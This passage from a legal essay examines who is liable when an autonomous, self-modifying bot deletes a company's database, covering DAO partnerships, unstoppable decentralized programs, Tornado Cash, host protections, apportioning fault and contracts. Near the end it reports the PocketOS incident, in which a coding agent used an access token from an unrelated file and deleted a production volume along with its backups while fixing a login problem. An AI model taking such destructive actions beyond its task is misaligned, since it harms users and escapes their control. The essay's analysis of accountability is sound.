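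In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, Goldman worries that people who buy tokens could take on unlimited liability for debts the organization already had. California law limits this risk because a new partner is not personally liable for what the partnership owed before they joined, though they can still be liable for obligations it takes on afterwards.

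Like *Garcia*, both rulings came at an early stage and decided only whether the claims could continue, so neither ordered anyone to pay. They were also made by trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The latest development Law360 lists in *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the case for the investors.

### Whether the bot's voters are partners

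ChaosBot's voters seem very unlike partners because the project sold nothing, charged no fees and had no money to share. Anyone with a GitHub account could vote for free, and voters received nothing when they left. Like partners, they helped run the project, arguably more than most token holders do, since they could change any line of its code.

The participants might have formed an unincorporated association, though it is doubtful that someone who clicked a thumbs-up symbol once and never came back was a member. Membership would have made little difference to their liability, since under California law a member of a nonprofit association is not liable for its debts merely for being a member.

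The shared wallet in version C makes a partnership more likely, depending on where the money comes from and where it can go. If supporters donate to the wallet and it only pays for servers, the volunteers are sharing a cost, and owning something together does not by itself create a partnership.

Now suppose the bot earns $2,000 a month repairing other people's software, and the people who vote on its code can also vote to divide the money among themselves. A court would probably see them as partners, because they would be running a business together and could take its profits. Leaving the money in the wallet might not change that. Lido had not distributed any profits to its token holders either, but Samuels alleged that it planned to.

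A harder case is a bot that earns fees under a rule that all the money must go towards running it. California allows a nonprofit association to carry on a business and spend the profit on its own purposes, so the voters would have a reasonable defence, provided they could not easily change the rule. If a majority could remove it by merging one code change, the company's lawyers would argue that the voters had controlled the profits all along.

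For the same reason, the people behind a bot like ChaosBot could become partners by approving a change that makes the bot sell a service and split the income. Someone who had stopped voting before then could plausibly argue that they never joined the business. A volunteer who supplied a server but had no vote and no share of the money could argue the same, although supplying the server may create other kinds of liability.

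### Liability for taking part in the wrong

Whoever wrote the fatal change may be liable even if there was no partnership, because people are responsible for wrongs they commit themselves. If that person hid a command in the change to destroy the database, the company would have a strong claim for deliberate damage. If the change was a mistake, the company would have to claim negligence, which is a weaker claim against a contributor than against an operator.

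The people who voted for the change did not write or run it, so a claim against them would usually depend on the rules for helping someone else commit a wrong. American courts generally hold a person liable if they joined a common plan to commit the wrong, or if they knew about it and gave substantial help or encouragement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the families of terrorism victims sued social media companies whose services the terrorists had used. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

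English courts also require a helper to have known the facts that made the conduct wrongful. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that two directors were not liable for helping their company infringe a trademark, because they did not know those facts. The company itself was liable without such knowledge. The help must also be more than trivial. In *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015), a charity had raised £1,730 and recruited two volunteers for a campaign in which activists damaged a fish farmer's cages. The court considered this help too minor to make the charity liable.

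Under these rules, liability depends largely on what each voter understood. Suppose one voter read the code, realised that it would wipe the company's database and approved it anyway. A second approved it after reading only the title, "Remove old connections", and a third voted against it. The first voter could well be liable, but the second probably would not be unless a court found that voters owe strangers a duty to read the code. The third did nothing wrong, although the CFTC's approach would still make them a member of the association.

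The voters' comments on GitHub might show what they knew. If several of them had agreed in advance to destroy the database, each would be responsible for its destruction, so the company would not have to prove whose vote was decisive.

Mersinger wanted the CFTC to take a similar approach with Bean and Kistner. Under the statute the agency enforces, a person is liable for aiding a violation if they knew about the wrongdoing and intentionally helped. She thought the founders clearly met this test because they had set up the DAO to continue a business they had been running illegally. Liability would then have depended on what they did rather than on whether they had voted. This approach is less helpful to the victim of an accident, because usually no one involved had the necessary knowledge. Partnership law is more useful to a victim when everyone was merely careless.

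### Legal wrappers

A group can avoid these risks by registering as a company or using some other legal form that limits its members' liability. People who run DAOs call this a legal wrapper. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* names Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states that had passed laws for this purpose by the time of *Sarcuni*. The Law Commission concluded in 2024 that England did not currently need a special legal form for DAOs.

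Wyoming offers two legal forms for a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Since 2021, a DAO has been able to register there as a kind of limited liability company. It must identify itself as a DAO in its name and founding document, keep a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers, and publicly identify the code that runs it. That code must be capable of being updated, a requirement that a bot that rewrites itself would meet. If the company approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, it dissolves.

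The second wrapper, available since July 2024, is the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. The 50 volunteers in version C are too few to form one, though they might reach 100 by admitting voters as members. The association can own property and be sued in its own name. It may run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it may not distribute profits to its members. Both laws are written for organisations with members, unlike proposals for companies run by software with no human members.

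A wrapper would turn version C into something like version B, with a legal person that operates the bot and is liable for what it does. The company could then deliver its lawsuit to an address instead of a chat box, and someone could defend the case without risking personal assets. But the group has to set up the wrapper before the harm occurs, because registering afterwards does not cancel what its members already owe. A wrapper also does not protect members from liability for their own wrongs, such as sabotaging the database.

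The main criticism of a wrapper is that it may hold too little money to pay the victim. Neither Wyoming law requires the group to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance against harm to strangers. If the wallet held $30,000, the company suing would be $370,000 short even if it won, and the members could vote to move the $30,000 elsewhere before the judgment.

A court can usually reverse a transfer made to keep money from a creditor, and in extreme cases it can make a company's owners pay its debts. Wyoming's Supreme Court held a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debt in *GreenHunter Energy v. Western Ecosystems* (2014), where the parent had left the subsidiary without enough money to pay a consultant. Both remedies require the victim to find the people who took the money or controlled the company, and a wallet address does not show its owner's name.

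Under a model law published in 2021 by COALA, a group of lawyers and blockchain researchers, if a DAO refused to pay a judgment, the members who had voted against paying would owe the money in proportion to their voting power. This would discourage members from withholding money the DAO could pay, but it would not help a victim if the DAO had never had any money.

Ordinary companies can be empty shells too, so the criticism applies to limited liability in general. It is stronger when a program can damage strangers' property, because strangers, unlike a bank or supplier, have no chance to check beforehand whether the group could pay. But unlimited liability does little for victims if no one can identify the members, and it gave Ooki DAO's members a reason to stay out of court. It would be fairer to limit the members' liability only if the group kept enough money or insurance to cover the harm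 its program was likely to cause.

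## Programs spread across many servers

A group that registers a company gives its victims someone to sue. Some developers want to avoid this by running a program on so many independent machines that no one owns it, no single host can stop it and no one can be held responsible for it. Version C of the running case, in which 50 volunteers each run a copy of the bot, comes close to this. Spreading a program out makes it much harder to stop, but gives less protection from liability to the people who launched it or keep it running.

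### How such a program runs

Each server keeps a full copy of the program, and the copies stay identical by processing the same messages in the same order. The servers compare results, so the majority can override a faulty copy. If one server goes offline, the others keep running the program.

Public blockchains run across many servers. Some store small programs called smart contracts, which move money or carry out other fixed steps when someone sends them a message. The developers of a smart contract can keep the power to change it or give up that power permanently.

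A bot like ChaosBot would fit only partly on a blockchain, because many machines repeat every step of a blockchain program, which makes heavy computing far too expensive. The bot's money and voting rules might be on the blockchain while the bot itself ran on ordinary servers. If it used a language model, the copies could disagree about what to do, so one server would probably have to choose each command and the others accept it. The company's lawyers could then ask whose machine sent the command that deleted the database, even though 50 people were running the bot.

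The program also needs money. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in the wallet, and a program can hold the key. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a market in which people advertise spare processors on a blockchain and software agents bid for them with money from their own wallets. The agents would earn this money by selling services, so they could keep running without a human paying for them.

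Xu accepts that no one can meaningfully fine or imprison a program, and relies on smart contracts and reputation instead. If one program hires another, for example, a smart contract holds the payment until the second program proves that it has done the job. This protects the two sides of a deal, but the company in the running case had no deal with the bot. It has no payment to withhold, and giving the bot a bad reputation score would not restore the company's database. The company would gain more from a bond, which is money the program had to set aside for people it harmed.

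### Why people want this

The best-known reason to spread a program across many servers is to resist censorship. A government can tap a central service or order it to close, but it would have to reach every machine in a network that has no centre. *Peer-to-Peer Law* (Dulong de Rosnay, 2016) gives the example of FireChat, an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to pass messages directly from phone to phone. Similar networks provide connections in rural areas and after disasters.

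Another reason is reliability. If each server is offline 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, three servers will all be offline at once about one millionth of the time (0.01^3). That assumption is reasonable for power cuts but not for bugs. If the bot merges a destructive change, all 50 copies will receive it.

Supporters also want credible neutrality. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained in a 2020 essay that a system has this quality if anyone can see from its design that it does not favour particular people. Someone who can alter the system could be bribed or threatened into favouring a friend or a government, so supporters would rather no one could. But one of Buterin's rules for neutrality is to avoid changing the system too often. A bot that merges new code every few hours would break that rule, and voters could easily approve a change that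 favoured themselves.

Some supporters also hope to avoid liability. National Magazine's *Liability with no control* discusses another article by Buterin, who observed that regulation was turning control over users' data and activity "from an asset to a liability". Developers who once wanted to control more things "just in case" now wanted to control fewer. This can be good for everyone, since a company cannot leak messages it cannot read. But developers who give up the power to stop a program also lose a way to intervene if it causes harm.

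Gavin Wood, another Ethereum founder, went further in a 2014 talk about "allegality". He argued that software with no operator could provide services that no court, police force or state could shut down. *Regulating DAOs*, by Bruce Schneier and Henry Farrell on Schneier on Security, recounts his argument and compares such software to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that follows the words written on its forehead until a rabbi erases a letter. Schneier and Farrell worry that if courts left such programs alone, anyone planning something illegal would have a reason to build one and "throw away the key".

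### Proving liability and enforcing a judgment

Wood conflates two problems for a victim. Liability is harder to establish if the victim's lawyers cannot find out who ran the program, or cannot show that any one person's carelessness caused the loss. A judgment is harder to enforce if the defendant has no money the court can reach, or if the court orders someone to stop the program and they cannot.

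Suppose a well-known programmer publicly launches a bot on 50 servers around the world and gives up control of it, and the bot then deletes a database. The victim knows whom to sue and can probably collect some damages if the programmer was careless and has assets. But the court cannot make the programmer turn off the bot. In the matplotlib dispute, by contrast, the operator could have stopped the program, but the victim could not identify the operator.

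The company in version C has already lost its data and wants $400,000, so it mainly needs to establish liability. Stopping the bot matters more to anyone it might harm next.

### Napster and Grokster

The music industry faced both problems in the early 2000s. Napster let people copy songs from each other's computers, but its own servers kept the index of who had which song. In 2001 a federal appeals court found that Napster probably contributed to its users' copyright infringement. According to EFF's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster Inc*, the court reasoned that Napster knew specific infringing material was available, could have blocked its suppliers, and failed to remove it. Napster shut down its service that July.

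Two companies that hoped to attract Napster's users, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed software that needed no central index. Searches passed between users' computers, and Grokster's software had some of the more powerful ones index files for the rest. The companies could not see which files people copied or when. The appeals court found them not liable, because they did not know of specific infringements and could not supervise their users.

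In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. It held that someone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement. The opinion contains much evidence of that purpose. StreamCast had drafted an advertisement asking what Napster's users would do to "get around" a court-ordered shutdown, and one of its executives had written that the goal was to get sued for the publicity. Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising that became more valuable as more people used the software.

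Removing the central server therefore did not protect either company, because the case was decided on what their staff had said and done. Grokster agreed to pay $50 million and stopped distributing its software that November. But the judgment did not remove the copies already on people's computers, and file-sharing continued through other programs on the same kind of network.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. A jury had awarded music companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a provider must have encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowledge alone was not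 enough. That leaves *Grokster* intact but undermines the part of *Napster* that relied on the company's knowledge and failure to act.

The rules in these copyright cases concern responsibility for infringement that users chose to commit. They would help the company in version C only if someone had promoted the bot as a way to destroy data. Boasting in a README that no one can stop the bot is not enough.

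### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the closest real example of a program that no one can stop. It mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from. A user pays a fixed amount, say 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret code. Anyone with the code can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

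Tornado Cash's developers could originally change the code that ran its pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which no one could alter or remove the code. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, alleging that it had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Its website and code repository went offline for a time, but the pools kept working.

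Six users sued, including one who had used the program to donate anonymously to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers. The sanctions statute let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. In November 2024, Judge Don Willett wrote for a federal appeals court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable pool code was not property, because no one could own it. An owner can normally exclude others from a thing, but no one could exclude anyone from the pools, and the sanctions had not stopped even the North Koreans from using them. Willett rejected the trial judge's comparison of the code to a vending machine because a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

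In this ruling, the court decided only what the Treasury could block under a 1977 statute, and expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that could be sanctioned. It did not consider whether the developers owed anyone compensation. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning does not seem to apply to groups that keep some control over their networks, as many do. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

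Unlike the pools, the bot in version C changes its code all the time, and each volunteer can unplug a server, so *Van Loon* would be little help to the people running it. But the ruling gives other developers a reason to give up control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that a group that keeps its code upgradable, as some DAO legislation requires, may expose that code to sanctions.

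The developers ended up in court even though they had given up control. Prosecutors in New York charged one of them, Roman Storm, arguing that his business included the website and other parts that people still ran. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

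In May 2024, a Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The court did not excuse him because the program ran independently, since he and his colleagues had designed it to work that way. He appealed. American policy has since become more lenient. Two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code "without ill-intent" is not a crime. The official added that the department would not approve new charges like the one that convicted Storm if the software was truly decentralised and only users controlled their money.

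Both prosecutions depended on what the developers knew about criminals using the program. In the running example, perhaps no one knew that the bot would delete anything. The Tornado Cash cases show that the people behind an unstoppable program can be brought to court, but they do not establish that those people must pay for harm it causes by accident.

### The people still within reach

Even if no one can stop the program, a victim can look for people who launched it, maintain it or make money from it. A court may also be able to order some of them to do something useful.

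| Person | The victim's best argument | What a court order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| First releaser | They launched a dangerous program without enough testing | Money, but perhaps not a shutdown |
| Maintainer | They kept writing or approving changes after signs of danger | A repair, if the servers accept it |
| Funder | They paid to keep it running despite knowing about the harm | An end to their payments |
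| Host who knows | They could have disconnected their server and did not | One fewer copy, and the server's logs |
| Website operator | They brought people to the program or managed its votes | Closure of the website |
| Someone who profits | They ran the program as a business, perhaps as a partner | Money, including what they earned |

The funder is probably the hardest to sue successfully for an accident, because donating money does not usually create a duty to supervise how others use it. A person who receives the bot's fees is easier to hold liable, particularly if receiving them makes that person a partner in the business.

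Maintainers have more power than the word "decentralised" suggests. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), a company that said hackers had locked it out of a large amount of bitcoin sued the developers who maintained the software, seeking to make them write a change that would return the coins. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of volunteers who could not force anyone to run such a change. The English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers owed duties to bitcoin owners because they controlled the official code. The case ended before trial, so no court decided the point. Also, unlike the bitcoin owners, the company in version C had not entrusted any property to the bot.

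American judges have been less receptive to claims against people who only write code. In *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023), investors who bought fraudulent tokens sued the company behind Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who later presided over Storm's trial, dismissed the claims and compared them to suing a payment app over a drug deal paid for through it. The comparison relies on the fraudsters having misused working software, so it would apply less well to a bot that deleted a database with no fraudster involved.

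### Notice and the protection of hosts

A host may have a defence in legislation written for internet companies. Legislators did not want these companies to have to check everything their customers stored, so these laws often protect a host until someone notifies it of a problem.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a service that stores users' material if the service removes infringing items after a copyright owner reports them. The service must also have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service explains that these conditions are optional, and that a company that ignores them loses the protection but does not automatically become liable. Cox, for example, had lost the protection but still won its case. The Act covers only copyright, so it would not apply to a deleted database.

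Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is broader and does not depend on notice. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If the bot had posted a false accusation written by a contributor, a volunteer might have a strong defence. But the company complains that the volunteer's machine sent a destructive command, which is not obviously publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court refused to apply section 230 to a claim that an app's speed display had encouraged reckless driving, because the claim concerned the app's design rather than what users had posted.

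The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal content and activity of every kind. Article 6 protects a service that stores information at a customer's request from liability if the service does not know of the illegality and acts quickly once it finds out. A court can still order the service to end an infringement. A cloud company that rents a server to the business in version B could probably rely on Article 6, at least for storing the bot's code.

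The protection is much less certain to cover running a program than storing one. A stored file does nothing until someone opens it, while a running bot uses the host's processor and connection to act on other people's machines. A cloud company can reply that it rents out processors and storage together, and that it knows no more about what its customers' programs are doing than about what is in their files. This argument is good for a company with a million customers but poor for a volunteer who chose this particular bot, installed it and left it running. The volunteer may not have a customer at all, since the Act defines one as a natural or legal person and the bot is neither. They would have to argue that they were storing the code for its contributors.

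Like Cox, a volunteer who falls outside all these rules could still win, because the company must prove its case against them.

### One volunteer among 50

A volunteer's liability depends largely on what they knew. Dulong de Rosnay describes a storage service that split each user's files into encrypted fragments and stored them on other users' disks. Neither these hosts nor the service's developers could read the fragments, so a host could hardly foresee any particular harm. The volunteers in version C knew more, because each had installed a program that strangers could rewrite and that could send commands across the internet.

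Suppose that a week before the deletion, another business had emailed one volunteer to say that the bot had wiped its files. If the volunteer read the email and did nothing, they would begin to look careless, because they could have disconnected the server in a minute. A volunteer who arranged not to receive such warnings might be treated no better. According to National Magazine, an appeals court in the *Aimster* file-sharing case (2003) treated it as wilful blindness when a company used encryption to avoid learning what its users copied.

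Even a careless volunteer can argue that disconnecting would have made no difference, because the other 49 copies would have deleted the database anyway. The strength of this argument depends on how the bot works. If only one server sent the command, its owner cannot easily make this argument, although another server might have sent the command instead. If all 50 sent it, a court might accept that each careless volunteer materially contributed to the loss, but those who received no warning may not have been careless.

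The design also determines how many volunteers a court must reach to stop the bot. If a single copy can run alone, all 50 servers must be disconnected. But many systems of this kind act only when more than two-thirds of the servers agree, or 34 of the 50. Disconnecting 17 would then stop the bot, though the total could rise again if anyone was free to join. An order against one volunteer would not stop the bot, but it could preserve the logs on that server and might reveal who else was involved.

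### Which court and which law

In *The Distributed Liability of Distributed Ledgers*, Zetzsche, Buckley and Arner argue that the organisers of a decentralised system may face the law of every place where it has users, rather than escaping every country's law as supporters sometimes imagine. They add that courts could spread liability across everyone who owns or operates the system.

The company first needs a court with authority over the defendant. Suppose the company is based in California and one of the volunteers lives in Germany. Under the US Constitution, a California court generally has authority over the volunteer only if the volunteer personally created some connection with the state. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the victim's living there is not enough. A volunteer who had never heard of the company and didn't know whose machines the bot would reach therefore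 has a good objection. If the company won in California because the volunteer did not appear in court, a German court could refuse to enforce the judgment on the same ground.

The company would therefore do better to sue in Germany, where the volunteer lives and probably keeps their money. EU rules generally allow this, and also let a claimant bring closely connected claims against defendants from several member states in one court. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the German court would usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the defendant acted elsewhere. That points to California law, but if the database was on a rented server in Ireland, for example, the lawyers could argue about where the damage occurred.

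Repeating this for 50 volunteers in a dozen countries would be expensive, so the company would probably choose two or three who had received warnings and had money. Prosecutors have more resources but face similar questions. Roman Sterlingov, who ran a cryptocurrency mixer called Bitcoin Fog, argued that Washington, D.C., was the wrong place to try him. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court found that his conduct was adequately tied to the city and that the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough.

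### Releasing something that no one can stop

The company's lawyers could avoid most of these difficulties by focusing on the person who launched the bot. They would argue that it is careless to release a program that can damage strangers' property if no one can stop it afterwards. That person's lack of control would then be part of the case against them instead of a defence.

*Scott v Shepherd* (1773) is a precedent for holding someone liable for a danger after it has left their hands. A man threw a lighted firework into a covered market. Two stallholders each threw it on to protect themselves and their goods, and it exploded in the claimant's face. The man who first threw it was liable, although he had no control over where it went next. The person who released the bot could point out that the stallholders acted in a panic, whereas the volunteers chose to run the bot. But that person had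 invited the volunteers to run it, so their choice is unlikely to break the chain of causation.

A more serious objection is that the argument covers too much. No one can recall open-source software once other people have copied it, and it would be absurd to call every programmer who publishes code negligent. Publishing code can also be a form of speech, and American courts began to protect it as such in the 1990s. Schneier and Farrell would distinguish between code that people read and discuss and code that someone runs to act on the world. On this view, launching the bot on 50 servers with a full wallet might be careless, but posting its source code would not be.

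The benefits of making a program unstoppable also matter. A messaging service for dissidents loses most of its value if someone holds an off switch, because the government can force that person to use it. The service also poses little danger to strangers' databases. The bot, however, has no set purpose that an off switch would defeat, and it can send commands to other people's machines, so a reasonable person would have much less excuse for leaving the switch out.

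Causation is a bigger problem for the company. Suppose a fault makes the bot destroy one $400,000 database a month, for a total loss of $4.8 million over a year. Turning the bot off after the first deletion would have prevented $4.4 million of that loss. An off switch would not have saved the first victim's database, because no one would have had a reason to use it before then. If the company was the first victim, it needs to show that the releaser should have tested the bot more thoroughly or given it less access. If earlier victims had already complained, the company has a much stronger claim based on the missing switch.

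The releaser might also be wrong to say that no one could stop the bot. It merges any change the voters approve, so they could approve one that shuts it down. A releaser who learned of the first deletion but neither proposed that change nor warned the volunteers would have a weak defense when the second victim sued.

A careful releaser could also have limited the danger without keeping personal control. For example, the bot could have shut itself down every month unless most of the volunteers chose to renew it. It could have started on three servers before expanding to 50, with no access to outside machines until it had a record of safe changes. These precautions take little effort, and they matter more for a program that no one can recall, because its releaser cannot correct mistakes later.

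## Dividing the loss and collecting it

Even if several people are liable for the deletion, the company may not get its $400,000 back. A court first decides how much of the loss each should bear, and the company then has to collect from people who may have vanished or have no money.

Suppose a jury blames the operator for 50% of the loss, the bot's developer for 20%, the contributor who wrote the harmful change for 10%, and the company itself for 20% because it kept no backup. Juries have no formula for setting these shares. They mostly compare how careless each party was and how much that carelessness contributed to the loss.

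### The missing backup

Subtracting the company's own share first leaves an award of $320,000. A backup would not have stopped the bot, but it would have made the deletion only an inconvenience, and courts reduce damages for carelessness that makes a loss worse. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the English Court of Appeal suggested reducing an injured driver's damages by 25% if a seat belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, and by 15% if it would have made them much less severe.

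According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason why such reductions could not apply to harm from AI. Its examples are users who ignore a system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. The company in the running case never used the bot, so only the missing backup counts against it. The company had reason to keep a backup even if it could not foresee a program that rewrites itself, because disks fail and employees delete things by mistake.

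In England, the victim's fault can reduce the award but not eliminate it. In the US, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia and, for most claims, in the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018, updated June 2026). Most other states reduce the award in proportion to the victim's fault, but many refuse any compensation to a victim who bears half or more of the blame.

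### If no one can find the operator

Under several liability, each defendant pays only their own share. If the operator has disappeared, the company can collect at most $80,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the contributor, or $120,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole $320,000 from the developer, who can then try to recover the others' shares.

If one party cannot pay, the *Uniform Comparative Fault Act*, an American model law from 1977, takes a middle course and divides that party's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. The table applies the same method to the missing operator's share and assumes that the contributor can pay.

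| Rule | Company collects | Company bears | Developer bears | Contributor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $120,000 | $280,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several | $320,000 | $80,000 | $280,000 | $40,000 |
| Missing share divided | $240,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| Any fault bars the claim | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under either of the first two rules, someone with 20% of the blame bears $280,000. ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, from a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, calls it unfair that a defendant who is 5% responsible may have to pay the shares of bankrupt co-defendants. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* gives the usual reply, that leaving an innocent victim with no way to collect would be worse. That reply is weaker here because the company was as much at fault as the developer. But a developer who lets anyone run a program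 anonymously makes a missing operator more likely, which is a good reason for the developer to bear more of that risk.

Several-only liability is especially bad for the victim in version C. If the 50 volunteers share the operator's 50% equally, each owes $4,000, which is probably less than it would cost to sue that volunteer. If they are partners, the company could collect the partnership's whole $200,000 share from any one of them.

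### Where each rule applies

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), also updated in June 2026, sorts the states into three groups:

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| Joint and several | Alabama, Delaware, Maryland, Massachusetts, North Carolina, Rhode Island, Virginia |
| Joint and several in some cases | The remaining 29 states, including California, New York and Texas |
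| Several-only | Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, Connecticut, Florida, Georgia, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, Michigan, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Wyoming |

The company could collect the full $320,000 from the developer in only three of the seven states in the first group: Delaware, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The other four are the only states where any fault by the company bars its claim.

The middle group varies a lot. In Texas, a defendant generally has to bear more than half the blame before a court can make them pay the whole award, so the developer would owe only $80,000. According to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability Reform*, defendants there can also name a responsible person outside the lawsuit, which may reduce their own share. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses but only severally liable for others, such as pain and suffering. The company's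 loss is economic, so a California court could make the developer pay all $320,000.

Arkansas applies its several-only rule to claims for injury, death and "property damage", according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability*. The developer might therefore want to argue first that lost data are not property, to defeat the negligence claim, and then that they are property, to pay only 20%.

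England, Ireland, Germany and Singapore generally make people who are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. Australian states mostly limit each careless defendant's liability to their own share when the claim is for property damage or financial loss. British Columbia has joint and several liability, but makes each defendant liable only for their own share if the victim was also at fault. The missing backup would therefore cost the company far more there than its own 20%.

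Article 12 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets victims of defective products hold manufacturers and others in the supply chain jointly and severally liable. This would not help the company, because the Directive does not cover its lost data.

### Claims between defendants

A defendant who pays more than their share can usually claim contribution from the others. In the running case, the developer who paid $320,000 could claim $40,000 from the contributor and $200,000 from the operator. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, the time limit generally starts when the developer pays, not when the bot deletes the database, so the developer could still have time to claim if the operator is identified years later. Alabama generally does not allow contribution, so a developer who paid a faultless victim there could have to bear the whole loss.

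In England, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets a court order whatever contribution is "just and equitable", from nothing to full reimbursement. With the operator missing, a judge might divide the $320,000 between developer and contributor two to one, in proportion to their blame, so that the developer bears about $213,000 and the contributor about $107,000. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* describes the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that compensates a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool and then seeks a contribution from the tool's developer.

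Under the same Act, a limit on liability that the victim agreed with one defendant before the damage also caps what the other defendants can recover from that defendant. Suppose a customer's contract limits a software supplier's liability to £10,000, and the supplier and an outside consultant together cause a £100,000 loss. If the consultant pays it all, they can recover at most £10,000 from the supplier, even if the supplier was mostly to blame and the consultant never signed the contract. The company in the running case had no contract with anyone connected to the bot, so no one would have this protection.

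### Moving the loss by contract

Companies that build software agents and the companies that use them usually agree in advance who will bear a loss, mostly through three kinds of contract term. A cap limits what one side can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other side for a loss, often including claims from outsiders. Acceptable-use terms forbid certain uses, such as running a program on other people's systems without permission, and a customer who breaks them may lose an indemnity or owe damages.

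Suppose the business in version B bought the agent software from its developer. Their contract caps the developer's liability to the business at $10,000 and requires the business to indemnify the developer against claims from outsiders. The company sues the developer and collects $320,000. The cap doesn't limit the company's claim, because the company never agreed to it. Without the indemnity, the developer could recover $240,000 from the business and the contributor and would bear the other $80,000. With it, the developer can recover the full $320,000 from the business if the business can pay, but it could collect nothing on an indemnity from a missing hobbyist.

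Customers usually bear the risk of what a software agent does, because suppliers provide it "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). The supplier may have little choice. Pinsent Masons note that developers of the most advanced models often disclaim liability for accuracy, and that suppliers that build on these models may pass the same limits on to their own customers.

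Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* says that a customer who accepts standard terms for an off-the-shelf product will find them difficult to challenge. However, English law requires many such terms to be reasonable, even between businesses, and EM Law (2026) advises that a disclaimer must be highly specific to pass that test. A clause that excludes "all loss from AI errors" is therefore riskier for a supplier than one that describes the error and how the customer can guard against it.

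The EU Directive also protects small software companies. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to claim reimbursement if that software is defective. The victim can still sue either of them.

### PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's data in April 2026 shows how much can depend on contracts. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a routine task in a test environment. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written before the data came back, the program ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token (a kind of password for programs) in an unrelated file and sent the command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

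The volume held both the live data and Railway's backups of it. Crane's most recent other copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that had failed and Railway for letting one command delete everything without confirmation. He had created the token to manage web addresses and says nothing warned him it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. Limiting which projects a token can reach only partly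 answers Crane, who also complained about what it could do there.

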